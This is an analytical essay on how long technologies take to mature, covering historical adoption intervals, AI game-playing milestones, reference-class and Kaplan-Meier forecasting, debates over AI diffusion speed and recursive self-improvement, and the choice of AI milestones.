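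When an event is missing, a threshold on a curve can take its place. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take*, did this for 13 technologies. They started each interval with the first laboratory prototype and ended it in the year when the number in use, or installed capacity for power generation, first reached 20 percent of its peak. They chose 20 percent because use is widespread at that level but can still grow, and they admit that 15 or 50 percent would have been as defensible.

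| Technology | Market | Prototype | On the market | 20% of peak | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |
| Solar panels on the grid | Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine | UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Cathode-ray television | US | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 44 |
| Wind power | Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Nuclear power | France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
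| Compact fluorescent bulb | UK | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 32 |
| Mobile phone | US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
| Lithium-ion battery | World | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 |
| Video recorder | UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Cash machine | UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
| LCD television | World | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| LED bulb | UK | 1992 | 2002 | not by 2016 | at least 24 |

Gross and colleagues report a median of 32 years, but their dates give that figure only if the LED bulb is counted as having crossed the threshold after 24 years. It had not, since LEDs were only 0.6 percent of the bulbs in British homes in 2016. Dropping the LED gives a median of 35.5 years. It should be treated as a censored case, which puts the median between 32 and 39 years, depending on when it crosses the threshold. (The paper also lists the fluorescent bulb at 33 years in one place, although its dates are 32 years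 apart.) These corrections don't change their conclusion that the process usually takes decades.

The car's 69-year interval surprised them, because Americans were buying cars in huge numbers long before 1954. But the country's fleet kept growing for the rest of the century and peaked in their data at 258 million vehicles in 2014, so 20 percent of the peak was a very high threshold. In 1954, when there were 53 million vehicles, the same definition would have set the threshold at about 11 million. The fleet passed that in the early 1920s, so the interval would have been under 40 years. A threshold set as a share of the peak rises for as long as the technology keeps growing, so the newer technologies in the table probably look faster than they will in hindsight.

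The start dates also involve choices. The interval for solar power starts with the silicon cell that Bell Laboratories made in 1954, but physicists had established the underlying effect in selenium in the 1870s. The gas turbine's interval is long partly because European rules restricted burning gas for electricity from 1975 to 1990. British generators took five years once they were allowed to build the turbines.

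Power generation technologies took a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for the other products. Among consumer goods, those that replaced a familiar product took 27 years and those that needed a new market took 35.5. Both differences are plausible. Power stations last for decades, so owners are slow to replace them, and LCD televisions could use existing broadcasts and sockets. But each group has only four or five members, and two of the four products that needed new markets were quick. Gross and colleagues also deliberately left out failed technologies.

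The economists Rajshree Agarwal and Barry Bayus found in 2002 that 30 American products took an average of 30 years from invention to first sale and another 14 before sales took off. In *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, Bento and Wilson found that the formative phase, the period of experiment and early sales before a market is established, lasted an average of 22 years for 16 energy technologies. They found no sign that unit size or initial cost explained the differences between technologies. The figures of 22, 30 and 32 years cover intervals with different starts and ends, so they are not comparable estimates of how long a technology takes.

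### The wait before the first demonstration

In a 2026 study of about 190 inventions in his newsletter Construction Physics, Brian Potter asked how much earlier each one could have been built, given the parts and knowledge of the time. This interval ends when the invention was built, which is about when the other intervals begin.

Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) gives the aeroplane as an example. Powered flight needed an engine that was light for its power, and such engines appeared around 1880, so the late 1880s are the earliest feasible date. The Wrights flew about 15 years after that, which the blog counts as only just late. Potter found that most of the inventions he studied could not have come much earlier, so useful things tend to appear fairly soon after they become possible.

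He used Claude, an AI model, to work through the inventions, which explains how one person could cover so many. The earliest feasible dates are therefore the model's judgements about what people could have done, and unlike the date of a flight, they cannot be looked up.

Potter's result is little help in estimating how long the first version takes to become good, because an invention can appear promptly and then stay bad for 50 years. But it is relevant to choosing a start date. If inventions usually appear soon after their parts exist, a late start date often marks the arrival of a missing part, and nobody could have improved the device before then.

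Crawford (2022), who has written on why the bicycle and the cotton gin came so late, says an invention can be delayed because it isn't technically possible yet or because it has no market. He adds that a delay needs explaining only when it is abnormally long. The same two reasons may explain slow intervals after the first demonstration. Nobody needed to cross the Atlantic by balloon, so the 195 years it took partly reflect a lack of interest, and a collector who counts them all as engineering time will badly overestimate how hard the engineering was.

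### The 30-year rule and Brooks's four time scales

A popular rule of thumb in computing is that an invention takes about 30 years to get from the laboratory to everyday use. Mother Jones' *Here's Why It Takes So Long* (2013) credits the computer scientist Bill Buxton with the argument and illustrates it with the mouse. Its inventors built it in 1963 and demonstrated it in 1968, but it didn't reach a personal computer until 1984 or come into wide use until the early 1990s. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, started in 1969, and internet access became common in the United States around 2000.

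Two examples that fit are weak evidence, particularly when the end point is as loose as "widely adopted". For example, the mouse's interval would be 21 years if it ended at the first personal computer that used one. The larger studies provide some support because their averages are similar, but they cover mostly energy technologies and household goods, and individual technologies in Gross and colleagues' table range from 20 to 69 years.

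The rule has had one public trial. In 2013 the journalist Timothy B. Lee applied it to self-driving cars, in an argument that appears in The Dish's *The Laboratory Lag* (2013). He started from a car that drove itself a long distance in 2005, and predicted commercial self-driving cars in the 2020s and wide adoption in the 2030s. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, so the first prediction has come true. But if he had started from the self-driving car on a motorway near Munich that Brooks saw in a talk in 1987, the rule would have predicted wide adoption by about 2017. Lee's forecast did well because of his start date, and he stated no rule for choosing it.

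Brooks thinks people go wrong by mixing up several clocks. In an essay of August 2026, he separates four:

- Research ideas take 10 to 20 years to become solid laboratory demonstrations, and sometimes far longer. He counts about 60 years for neural networks.
- Hype can build within months. In mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for AI agents, and a year later almost every AI advertisement on the buses was for them.
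- Deployment at scale, starting from a well-engineered product, typically takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware.
- Reshaping an economy takes more than 50 years of continuous use at scale.

Brooks's software example is the operating system Unix. Bell Labs began it in 1969, and companies were selling versions 15 years later, but Microsoft Windows became the dominant operating system. Linux, a free relative of Unix, began in 1991. Within five years every computer science student had heard of it, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Copying software costs nothing, so the time needed to build factories cannot explain the delay. Brooks attributes it to people waiting to see how others fare or not wanting to change how they work.

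The four scales are the opinion of Brooks, who has had a long career in robotics and backs them with cases he remembers. He doesn't list the technologies he drew them from or count those that broke the pattern. One case comes from his own work. *Deployment at scale takes decades* describes a contribution he made 40 years earlier to a field that took 30 years to start becoming practical and is now central to drones and mobile robots. His separation of the scales is more useful than the durations he assigns to them. The interval from first demonstration to maturity mostly falls between his first and third scales, when a demonstration becomes a well-engineered product, and he gives no duration for that step.

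### How long AI took to pass from beginner to expert

AI Impacts collected intervals for AI by recording when programs reached the level of a human beginner and then of the best humans at several tasks. These dates are defined by human skill, so they are easier to compare across tasks than dates of commercial success would be.

| Task | First attempt | Beginner level | Top human level | Years from beginner to top |
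|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1951 | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | 1968 | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 1998 | about 2019 | about 21 |
| Image labelling | before 1998 | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses 2006 as the end date for chess. That year a program, Rybka, reached a rating of 2902 on the Elo scale, which measures players' strength from their results, while the best human rating was 2851. Most people would give 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but AI Impacts chose the later date because winning one match does not make a player the stronger one. Using 1997 would make the interval 40 years. The start date is less certain, because it comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for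 it, and another unsourced chart has a machine at beginner level around 1950.

The draughts dates are no more certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates beginner-level play to 1956, largely because Arthur Samuel showed his program on television that year and a demonstration to IBM's shareholders is said to have raised the share price. The interval ends in 1994, when the program Chinook became champion without ever having beaten Marion Tinsley, who withdrew after six draws because he had pancreatic cancer. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so draughts is the only task in the table for which the best possible result is known.

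For Go the difficulty was again that one match proves little. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program by Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, supports the date with a later version that won 89 of 100 games against the May version. On rating scales like Elo's, the odds multiply from one opponent to the next. If the May version would beat Ke Jie with probability $p$, the later version's odds against him are

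$$\frac{89}{11}\times\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is better than even whenever $p$ is above 11 percent. Since the May version had just won the match, that is a safe assumption, although programs do not always follow the rating scale as neatly as people do.

The figure for the video game StarCraft comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). The interval ends when AI reaches high professional level, a slightly easier target than beating every human player.

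The intervals in the last column fall from decades to three years, but the three-year figure, for image labelling, is weak evidence that AI is getting faster. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set its beginner level at the median score of five people who tried the task with no time limit and in differing conditions. These people had been recognising objects since infancy and lacked only practice with the test's categories, so the range from "untrained" to "trained" is much narrower than the range from someone who has just learned how a knight moves to a world chess champion. Programs had also needed more than 14 years to reach even the untrained level, so image labelling took at least 17 years measured from the first attempts.

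## Turning the intervals into a forecast

*Reference-class forecasting* means predicting how long something will take from how long similar things took in the past. Those past cases are called the *reference class*. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the method in the late 1970s because people who plan a project by thinking through its steps usually underestimate how long it will take.

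The forecaster first writes down the event and a rule for which past cases count, then lists the interval for every case that fits the rule, including those that have not finished. The median is the central estimate and the spread gives a range. If the new case has already been going for some years, the forecaster drops the past cases that finished in less time. Last, the forecaster adjusts for anything special about the new case, but only if separate evidence supports the adjustment.

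### Six crossings of the Channel

Suppose an inventor has just demonstrated a new kind of machine and wants to know when one will cross the English Channel. The six past intervals are 0, 2, 4, 6, 14 and 18 years. The median is halfway between 4 and 6, so the forecast is five years. The mean is higher, at 7.3 years, because of the long intervals for the telegraph cable and the pedalled aircraft. One extremely slow technology can raise the mean without limit but barely moves the median, so the median is usually the better summary.

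Now suppose seven years pass and nobody has crossed. Four of the six technologies had succeeded by then, so only the cases of 14 and 18 years remain, and the median becomes 16. The inventor expected to wait five years at the start and, after waiting seven, should expect to wait nine more. The expected wait grows because seven years of failure are evidence that the machine is not one of the quick ones. If the six intervals had instead been 8, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12 years, the median after seven years would still be 10, and the expected wait would have fallen from ten years to three.

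Most of the disputed dates don't change the median. It stays at five years if the cable's interval ends in 1850, if the hovercraft's starts in 1955, or if human-powered flight's starts in the 1930s. Starting radio's interval with Hertz's experiments of 1888 raises the median to 8.5 years.

### How rough the range is

If the new machine comes from the same population as the six, it is equally likely to finish in any position among the seven. It therefore has a one in seven chance of being slower than all of them. With $n$ past cases, the chance that a new one falls between the fastest and the slowest is

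$$\frac{n-1}{n+1},$$

which is 71 percent for six cases. So even a forecast as vague as "between 0 and 18 years" should fail about three times in ten.

The median is uncertain too. Each past case had an even chance of falling on either side of the true median, so the chance that all six fell on the same side is $2\times(1/2)^6$, or about 3 percent. A forecaster can be 97 percent confident that the true median is between 0 and 18 years, but only 78 percent confident that it is between 2 and 14. These figures are optimistic because they rest on the assumption that the six cases are a random and independent sample. The cases are all famous inventions, and people who built the later ones had learned from the earlier ones.

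The Atlantic's five completed intervals, with their median of 21 years, give an even vaguer answer. After 25 years without a crossing, only the steamship's 31 years and the balloon's 195 remain. Their median is 113 years, but no technology in the list took close to 113 years. A better forecast is that the wait could be another six years or another 170.

### Adding the technologies that have not arrived

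Censored cases still carry information. If people have been trying to cross the Channel with a seventh technology for 20 years without success, its interval is longer than 20 years, so a forecaster should neither leave it out nor enter it as 20.

The standard solution is the *Kaplan-Meier estimate*, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. At each time when at least one case finished, the forecaster divides the number that finished by the number still waiting just before, and so gets the chance of finishing at that point. Multiplying together the chances of *not* finishing gives the share still waiting after $t$ years:

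$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is a time at which cases finished, $d_i$ is the number that finished then, and $n_i$ is the number that were still waiting. The Channel data with the extra technology look like this.

| Years since first demonstration | Waiting just before | Crossed | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 71% |
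| 4 | 5 | 1 | 57% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 43% |
| 14 | 3 | 1 | 29% |
| 18 | 2 | 1 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 14% |

The share still waiting first drops below half at six years, so the median rises from five years to six. For someone who has already waited seven years, the median rises from 16 years to 18. The bigger change is at the end of the table, where the curve stops at 14 percent instead of reaching zero, so the data no longer imply that every technology's wait ends within 18 years. The curve is rough because there are so few cases, and the 43 percent figure has a standard error of about 19 percentage points.

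In this example, simple counting would have given the same answer because the censored case outlasted all the others. The formula is more useful when the censored case is young. If the seventh technology were only five years old, it would count among those waiting at 0, 2 and 4 years and then leave the calculation. The estimated share still waiting after six years would be 38 percent, compared with 33 percent if the case were left out and 29 percent if it were treated as having crossed at five years.

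The method assumes that a censored case has the same prospects as any other case still unresolved at that age. This is doubtful for crossing the Atlantic by hovercraft or pedalled aircraft, which hardly anyone has a reason to try. The Atlantic estimate is also weak because its curve stays at 43 percent from year 31 until year 195, then falls to zero when a single balloon gets across.

### Choosing a start date for deep learning

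Applying this to deep learning requires a reference class whose intervals end in something like maturity. The 13 technologies that Gross and colleagues studied are the best available, although their intervals end in wide use rather than dependability. With the LED bulb treated as a censored case, the Kaplan-Meier median is 39 years. It is nearly 32 years, because an estimated 50.8 percent of the technologies have still not reached wide use by then.

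Four events are plausible starting points. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, a network with one layer of adjustable weights that learned to classify simple patterns. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way of working out how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep network, won a photo-labelling contest by a wide margin. The transformer followed in 2017.

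| Start | Years elapsed by 2026 | Start plus 39 years | Median date using only slower cases | Slower cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 1958 | 68 | 1997 | 2027 | 1 |
| Backpropagation, 1986 | 40 | 2025 | about 2036 | 4 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 | 2051 | 2051 | 13 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 2056 | 2056 | 13 |

The simple forecast varies by 59 years depending on the start date. If deep learning has not matured yet, the first two dates in the third column are already wrong, and the fourth column applies instead. Its dates still differ by 29 years. Starting from the perceptron gives the earliest of these, but only because a single technology in the class, the car, took longer than 68 years to mature. That forecast rests on one case, so it is worth very little.

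Counting from the transformer, the Channel intervals suggest a different date, 2033. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so only the cases of 14 and 18 years remain, and their midpoint is 16 years. Counting from backpropagation or the perceptron, more time has already passed than in any case on the list, so the method gives no date. But the Channel intervals each end in a feat, and deep learning has already achieved some feats. AlphaGo defeated the top-ranked Go player five years after AlexNet and 31 years after backpropagation.

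The right starting date depends on what we count as the technology. The perceptron had only one trainable layer, so it was a forerunner of deep learning rather than a poor version of it. The transformer is a design within deep learning, so starting there would be like dating the aeroplane from the first jet. That leaves 1986 and 2012 as possible starting dates.

The networks of the 1980s fit the definition of a first demonstration better, because they had several layers, learned, and were bad at most things. Brooks counts about 20 years between good image networks trained with backpropagation and 2012, when such networks took over image labelling, and says people declared the approach dead many times in between. AlexNet is more like Fulton's steamboat, a version good enough to start an industry.

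The argument for dating deep learning from 2012 is that earlier researchers lacked the data and computing power to make deep networks work well. Counting the earlier decades as development time may exaggerate how slowly the technology improves once the data and computing power exist. But using the same rule for every technology matters more than which of the two dates is chosen. If deep learning starts with the first version that worked well, cars and solar panels should too, which would shorten their intervals. A forecaster who starts deep learning in 2012 but every other technology at its first laboratory prototype will get a date that is too late.

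### Extrapolating a trend instead

Another approach ignores other technologies and extends the record of the one in question. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, describe trend extrapolation as the most widely used statistical method of forecasting. If a measure of performance now stands at $P$, doubles every $D$ years and has to reach $X$, the time remaining is

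$$D\,\log_2\frac{X}{P}.$$

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' best example is chess. In the 1995 edition of their textbook on AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say most other attempts to forecast AI have done badly, perhaps because people were predicting something as vague as machine intelligence and had no rating scale for it. Even the chess forecast is right only if winning one match counts as overtaking Kasparov. By the stricter test AI Impacts used, programs did not overtake the best human players until 2006.

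Extrapolation avoids the problem of the start date, and it uses current data that a reference class leaves out. When the trend is fast, even a large error in the target moves the forecast date only a little. If a measure doubles every four months, as some measures of AI have recently done, a target that is ten times too low makes the forecast only 13 months too early. The method fails if the trend changes or if the measure is not what users need. It can also miss a new technology that is improving on a different measure.

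The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is an extreme case. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* collects the fastest crossings since Columbus and looks for sudden jumps. It fits a straight or exponential trend to the records up to each date, then calculates how many years of progress at the old rate each new record equalled. Alcock and Brown averaged 106 knots on their 1919 flight. Steamship records had been rising by roughly a quarter of a knot a year, so the flight equalled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

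| Year | Crossing | Knots | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's second voyage | 5.8 | 1,465 |
| 1884 | *Oregon* (steamship) | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | First non-stop flight | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
| 1973 | Concorde | 1,035 | 19 |
| 1974 | SR-71 | 1,569 | 21 |

Someone extrapolating the speed of liners would have expected 106 knots in about 2270. But the Wrights' aeroplane of 1903 could already do about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the best liners a few years later, and aircraft got faster every year after that. This progress did not appear in the Atlantic records until an aeroplane could carry enough fuel to cross. Anyone tracking the speed and range of aircraft could have predicted the jump.

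The size of a jump in years also depends on how fast progress was before it. Concorde gained hundreds of knots, yet it counts for only 19 years because aircraft had been improving quickly. Columbus's second voyage has the largest figure in the table mainly because his first was slow. AI Impacts attributes the difference to chance and inexperience rather than better ships. The researchers did not verify their data. The wider project found ten jumps of more than a century across 37 trends, but that isn't a reliable rate for technology in general, because people suggested many of the trends expecting to find jumps in them.

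The interval method would have forecast the 1919 flight much better than the liners' speed trend. At the end of 1903, a forecaster could have listed three technologies that had crossed the Atlantic, after 6, 21 and 31 years, and the balloon, which still hadn't crossed after 120. The median of the four is 26 years, which gives a forecast of 1929. That is ten years late, compared with about 350 for the liners' trend. Some of this success is luck, because moving the steamship's start back to 1783 changes the forecast to 1941. Still, the flight's interval of 16 years was fairly ordinary, even though its speed was far above the trend.

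### Whether past lags apply to AI

A reference class is useful only if the new case belongs in it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does, so they expect its large economic effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about their work, Narayanan divides the path into four successive stages: methods such as large language models, products such as an AI code editor, early adoption by individuals making simple apps, and the adaptation of whole organisations and their rules.

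A guide to the argument in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology says that each stage has its own speed limit, and that the effects would probably be slow even if AI's abilities kept advancing rapidly. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the harm the delay causes. Better technology alone would not fix this, because the obstacle is getting many institutions to change together.

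One of their examples is ChatGPT's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nearly a year after OpenAI released the first of them, fewer than 1 percent of free users and 7 percent of paying users were choosing one on a given day, according to figures from OpenAI's chief executive that Narayanan cites in O'Reilly. This supports the claim that people can be slow to use a capability already available to them. But the guide adds that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a small change to the product removed much of the delay.

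By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan could point to ordinary economic growth in the United States, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and pay even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable to AI. These figures are consistent with slow diffusion, but we would also see them shortly before a fast change, so they are stronger evidence against forecasts of upheaval by 2026 than against forecasts of upheaval by 2030. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that their argument about slow adoption does not cover criminals, who can misuse a new model without waiting for an organisation to reorganise.

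Brooks reaches a similar view by looking at hardware. He argues that satisfying the first few dozen customers is far easier than working at scale. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's driverless taxis in 2012. Waymo may now operate about 4,000 taxis in San Francisco, a small number compared with the city's ordinary cars. One recently dropped him at the wrong place, even though he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

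*AI 2027*, a scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, takes the opposite view. In it, AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into months, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. If this happens, the past is a poor guide, because earlier technologies did not design their own successors. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, predicted in an essay what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call the essay's technical predictions eerily accurate but say its predictions about society mostly pointed the wrong way, which Kokotajlo has conceded. One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if AI's abilities follow trends and their effects on society do not.

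### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, a company that builds AI. Its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* says that its model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that goes into the company's products and systems, and that a typical engineer now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the latest model as they would have without AI, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

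Tests of research ability give a mixed picture:

- Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and tells it to make the program run faster. In May 2025 the average speed-up was about threefold, and by April 2026 it was about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would gain far less.
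- Agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap in performance in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.
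- Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models what they would do next. A judge, also Claude, preferred the best model's suggestion 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent five months earlier. On another 127 occasions when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

These results come from a company with an interest in them, and in one case its own model was the judge. Even so, they are strong evidence that AI now does much of the routine work of building AI, though weaker evidence that it can decide what to work on. Anthropic replies that big new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

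Speeding up most of a job has a limited effect if the rest stays slow. Computer scientists call this *Amdahl's law*. If a share $p$ of the work goes $s$ times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

When 80 percent of the work goes 50 times faster, the whole job goes only 4.6 times faster, and no speedup $s$ on that 80 percent can make the whole job more than five times faster. This has already happened at Anthropic, where code review by engineers has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of the code.

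### How strong the feedback is

This kind of feedback has a long history. Engineers use computers to design computers, and farmers use machines to grow food for the people who build the machines. Its effect depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback has been too weak to do this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more researchers.

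They work out what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with no further growth in staff or computing power. In simplified form, the condition is

$$r\times e\times c>1.$$

Here $r$ is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster, $e$ is how much research effort rises when models get better by one point, and $c$ is how many points models gain when algorithms become more efficient. Points are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. The economists put $r$ at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency both seemed to be tripling each year, and $c$ at about 6.5. So $e$ has to exceed $1/6.5$, which means research effort has to rise by more than about 15 percent per point.

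To estimate the actual figure, they take the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points between a Claude model of February 2025 and a recent one:

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16}\approx 0.087$$

That is about 9 percent per point, well short of 15. To meet the condition, researchers would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive over the same 16 points. Since the fourfold figure is probably too high, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was too weak to sustain itself over this period, though it seems to be getting stronger.

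This conclusion is less secure because the 9 percent is an average. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight had brought the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 17 percent per point, which is above the threshold. If the whole gain were threefold instead, the figure would be below it. The value of $r$ is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster but algorithms are not improving proportionally faster, $r$ is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15 percent.

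Two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft in a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced models. They list reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, but they find none of these reasons overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Other models of the same process differ on how explosive it could be. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a second loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research elsewhere makes growth become infinite within six years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such growth is harder to get than such models suggest, because the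 time each loop takes has to shrink rapidly towards zero. If every new generation of AI takes six months to build, ten generations take five years, however good they are, but if the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, even infinitely many generations would fit into one year.

### What a faster laboratory would shorten

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply to the prospect of AI improving itself is that the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie largely outside the technology, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also thought in September 2025 that the field was nowhere near self-improving AI. Anthropic's later results make that view harder to maintain, but the main reply does not depend on it. Anthropic accepts part of that reply. It says that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, and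 that for most people such bottlenecks will still set the pace.

The 13 technologies give a rough idea of how much time AI could save. The median time from prototype to first sale is 18 years. The median from first sale to wide use is 17 years, leaving out the LED bulb. If AI cut the first interval to nothing and didn't change the second, a typical technology would still take 17 years to spread. Software needs no factories, but Brooks's examples suggest that it can be just as slow.

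Much of the dispute is therefore about adoption. Deep learning should become dependable earlier than that, and fewer of those outside obstacles apply at that stage, so faster research should help more. Shortages of computing power and real use would still slow the work. The DC-3's designers could learn from years of other people's airline service. If developers likewise discover AI's faults mainly by watching customers use it, even faster laboratories will spend part of their time waiting for that use.

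## Choosing milestones for deep learning

Milestones for deep learning have to be chosen before the results are in, whereas historians of aviation can choose theirs knowing what happened next. In Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), the software engineer Steve Newman proposed four criteria for a good milestone. It should be clearly defined and easy to evaluate. It should be tied to something important, such as an effect on the economy. It should test the ability people care about, not a stand-in for it. It should also leave no room for degenerate solutions, which satisfy the milestone's wording without demonstrating the ability. Many past AI milestones failed one of the last two criteria.

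### Proxy tasks and flukes

A *proxy task* is an easily scored task that stands in for the ability one cares about. Early computer scientists wanted to know whether a machine could reason like a person. That is hard to measure, so they asked whether a machine could play good chess. Good chess turned out to need only a mechanical search through possible moves and some rules of thumb for judging positions, and the programs that beat the best human players couldn't reason about anything else.

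The bar exam is a more recent case. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could pass it. Newman pointed out that the model could not have practised law, because it lacked a long-term memory, could not reason reliably for long and sometimes made up facts. Models have since improved on all three, but the exam is still a poor test for them. It works for people because someone who can pass it usually has the other abilities a lawyer needs. A law graduate can remember what a client said last week, for example, so the exam does not need to test that.

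Proxy tasks tend to be small and self-contained. Everything a chess player needs is on the board, and everything a candidate needs to know about an exam question is in the booklet. This makes the tasks easy to score, but it also means that methods can succeed on them and fail elsewhere. Newman noticed that AI had often beaten expectations on artificial problems while self-driving cars kept falling short. He doubts that this is a coincidence, though self-driving cars are his only real-world example.

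His example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book written by a simple program called Racter. The book meets the milestone "first published work of fiction by a computer", but a typical sentence is "Happily and sloppily a skipping jackal watches an aloof crow." The publisher would probably not have wanted it if a person had written it. Any milestone of the form "an AI does this for the first time" has the same weakness, because one fluke or one lenient judge is enough to meet it.

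Newman also writes that after a program passes a test, people usually see how it works, decide that the test never required intelligence and propose another. Others then accuse them of moving the goalposts. Changing the test is sometimes right, because a chess program that can't do anything else shows that chess was the wrong test. But someone who finds a reason to change the test after every success is no longer making a claim that evidence could count against.

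### The 32 milestones of 2016

The best-known list comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which surveyed 352 machine learning researchers about the future of AI. Random subsets of them estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, ranging from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. The researchers thought 20 of the milestones would more likely than not be reached within ten years.

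In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Patrick Levermore (2023) judged that AI had met ten of the 32 milestones by February 2023. The table compares these ten with the years by which the pooled 2016 forecasts gave them an even chance of success. Levermore does not date the individual successes. The poker date is when Pluribus, a program that beat top professionals, was published.

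| Milestone | Even chance by | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | July 2019 |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2022 | by February 2023 |
| Answer simple factual questions using the internet | 2023 | by February 2023 |
| Group pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes | 2023 | by February 2023 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | by February 2023 |
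| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | by February 2023 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the internet | 2026 | by February 2023 |
| Answer factual questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | by February 2023 |
| Explain its own moves in a game | 2026 | by February 2023 |
| Turn a short video of a scene into one from a new angle | 2028 | by February 2023 |

The list includes only milestones that had been met, and at least nine of the ten came early, so it makes the researchers look too cautious. By February 2023, six of the 32 milestones had passed the date by which the researchers gave them an even chance of being met (one of them only just). Levermore counts only two of the six as met, poker and sorting. The other four were beating the best players at StarCraft and at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Levermore concludes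 that AI had moved faster than researchers expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

He also gave the forecasts a *Brier score*, which is the average squared gap between the probability $f_i$ that a forecaster gave an event and the outcome $o_i$, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

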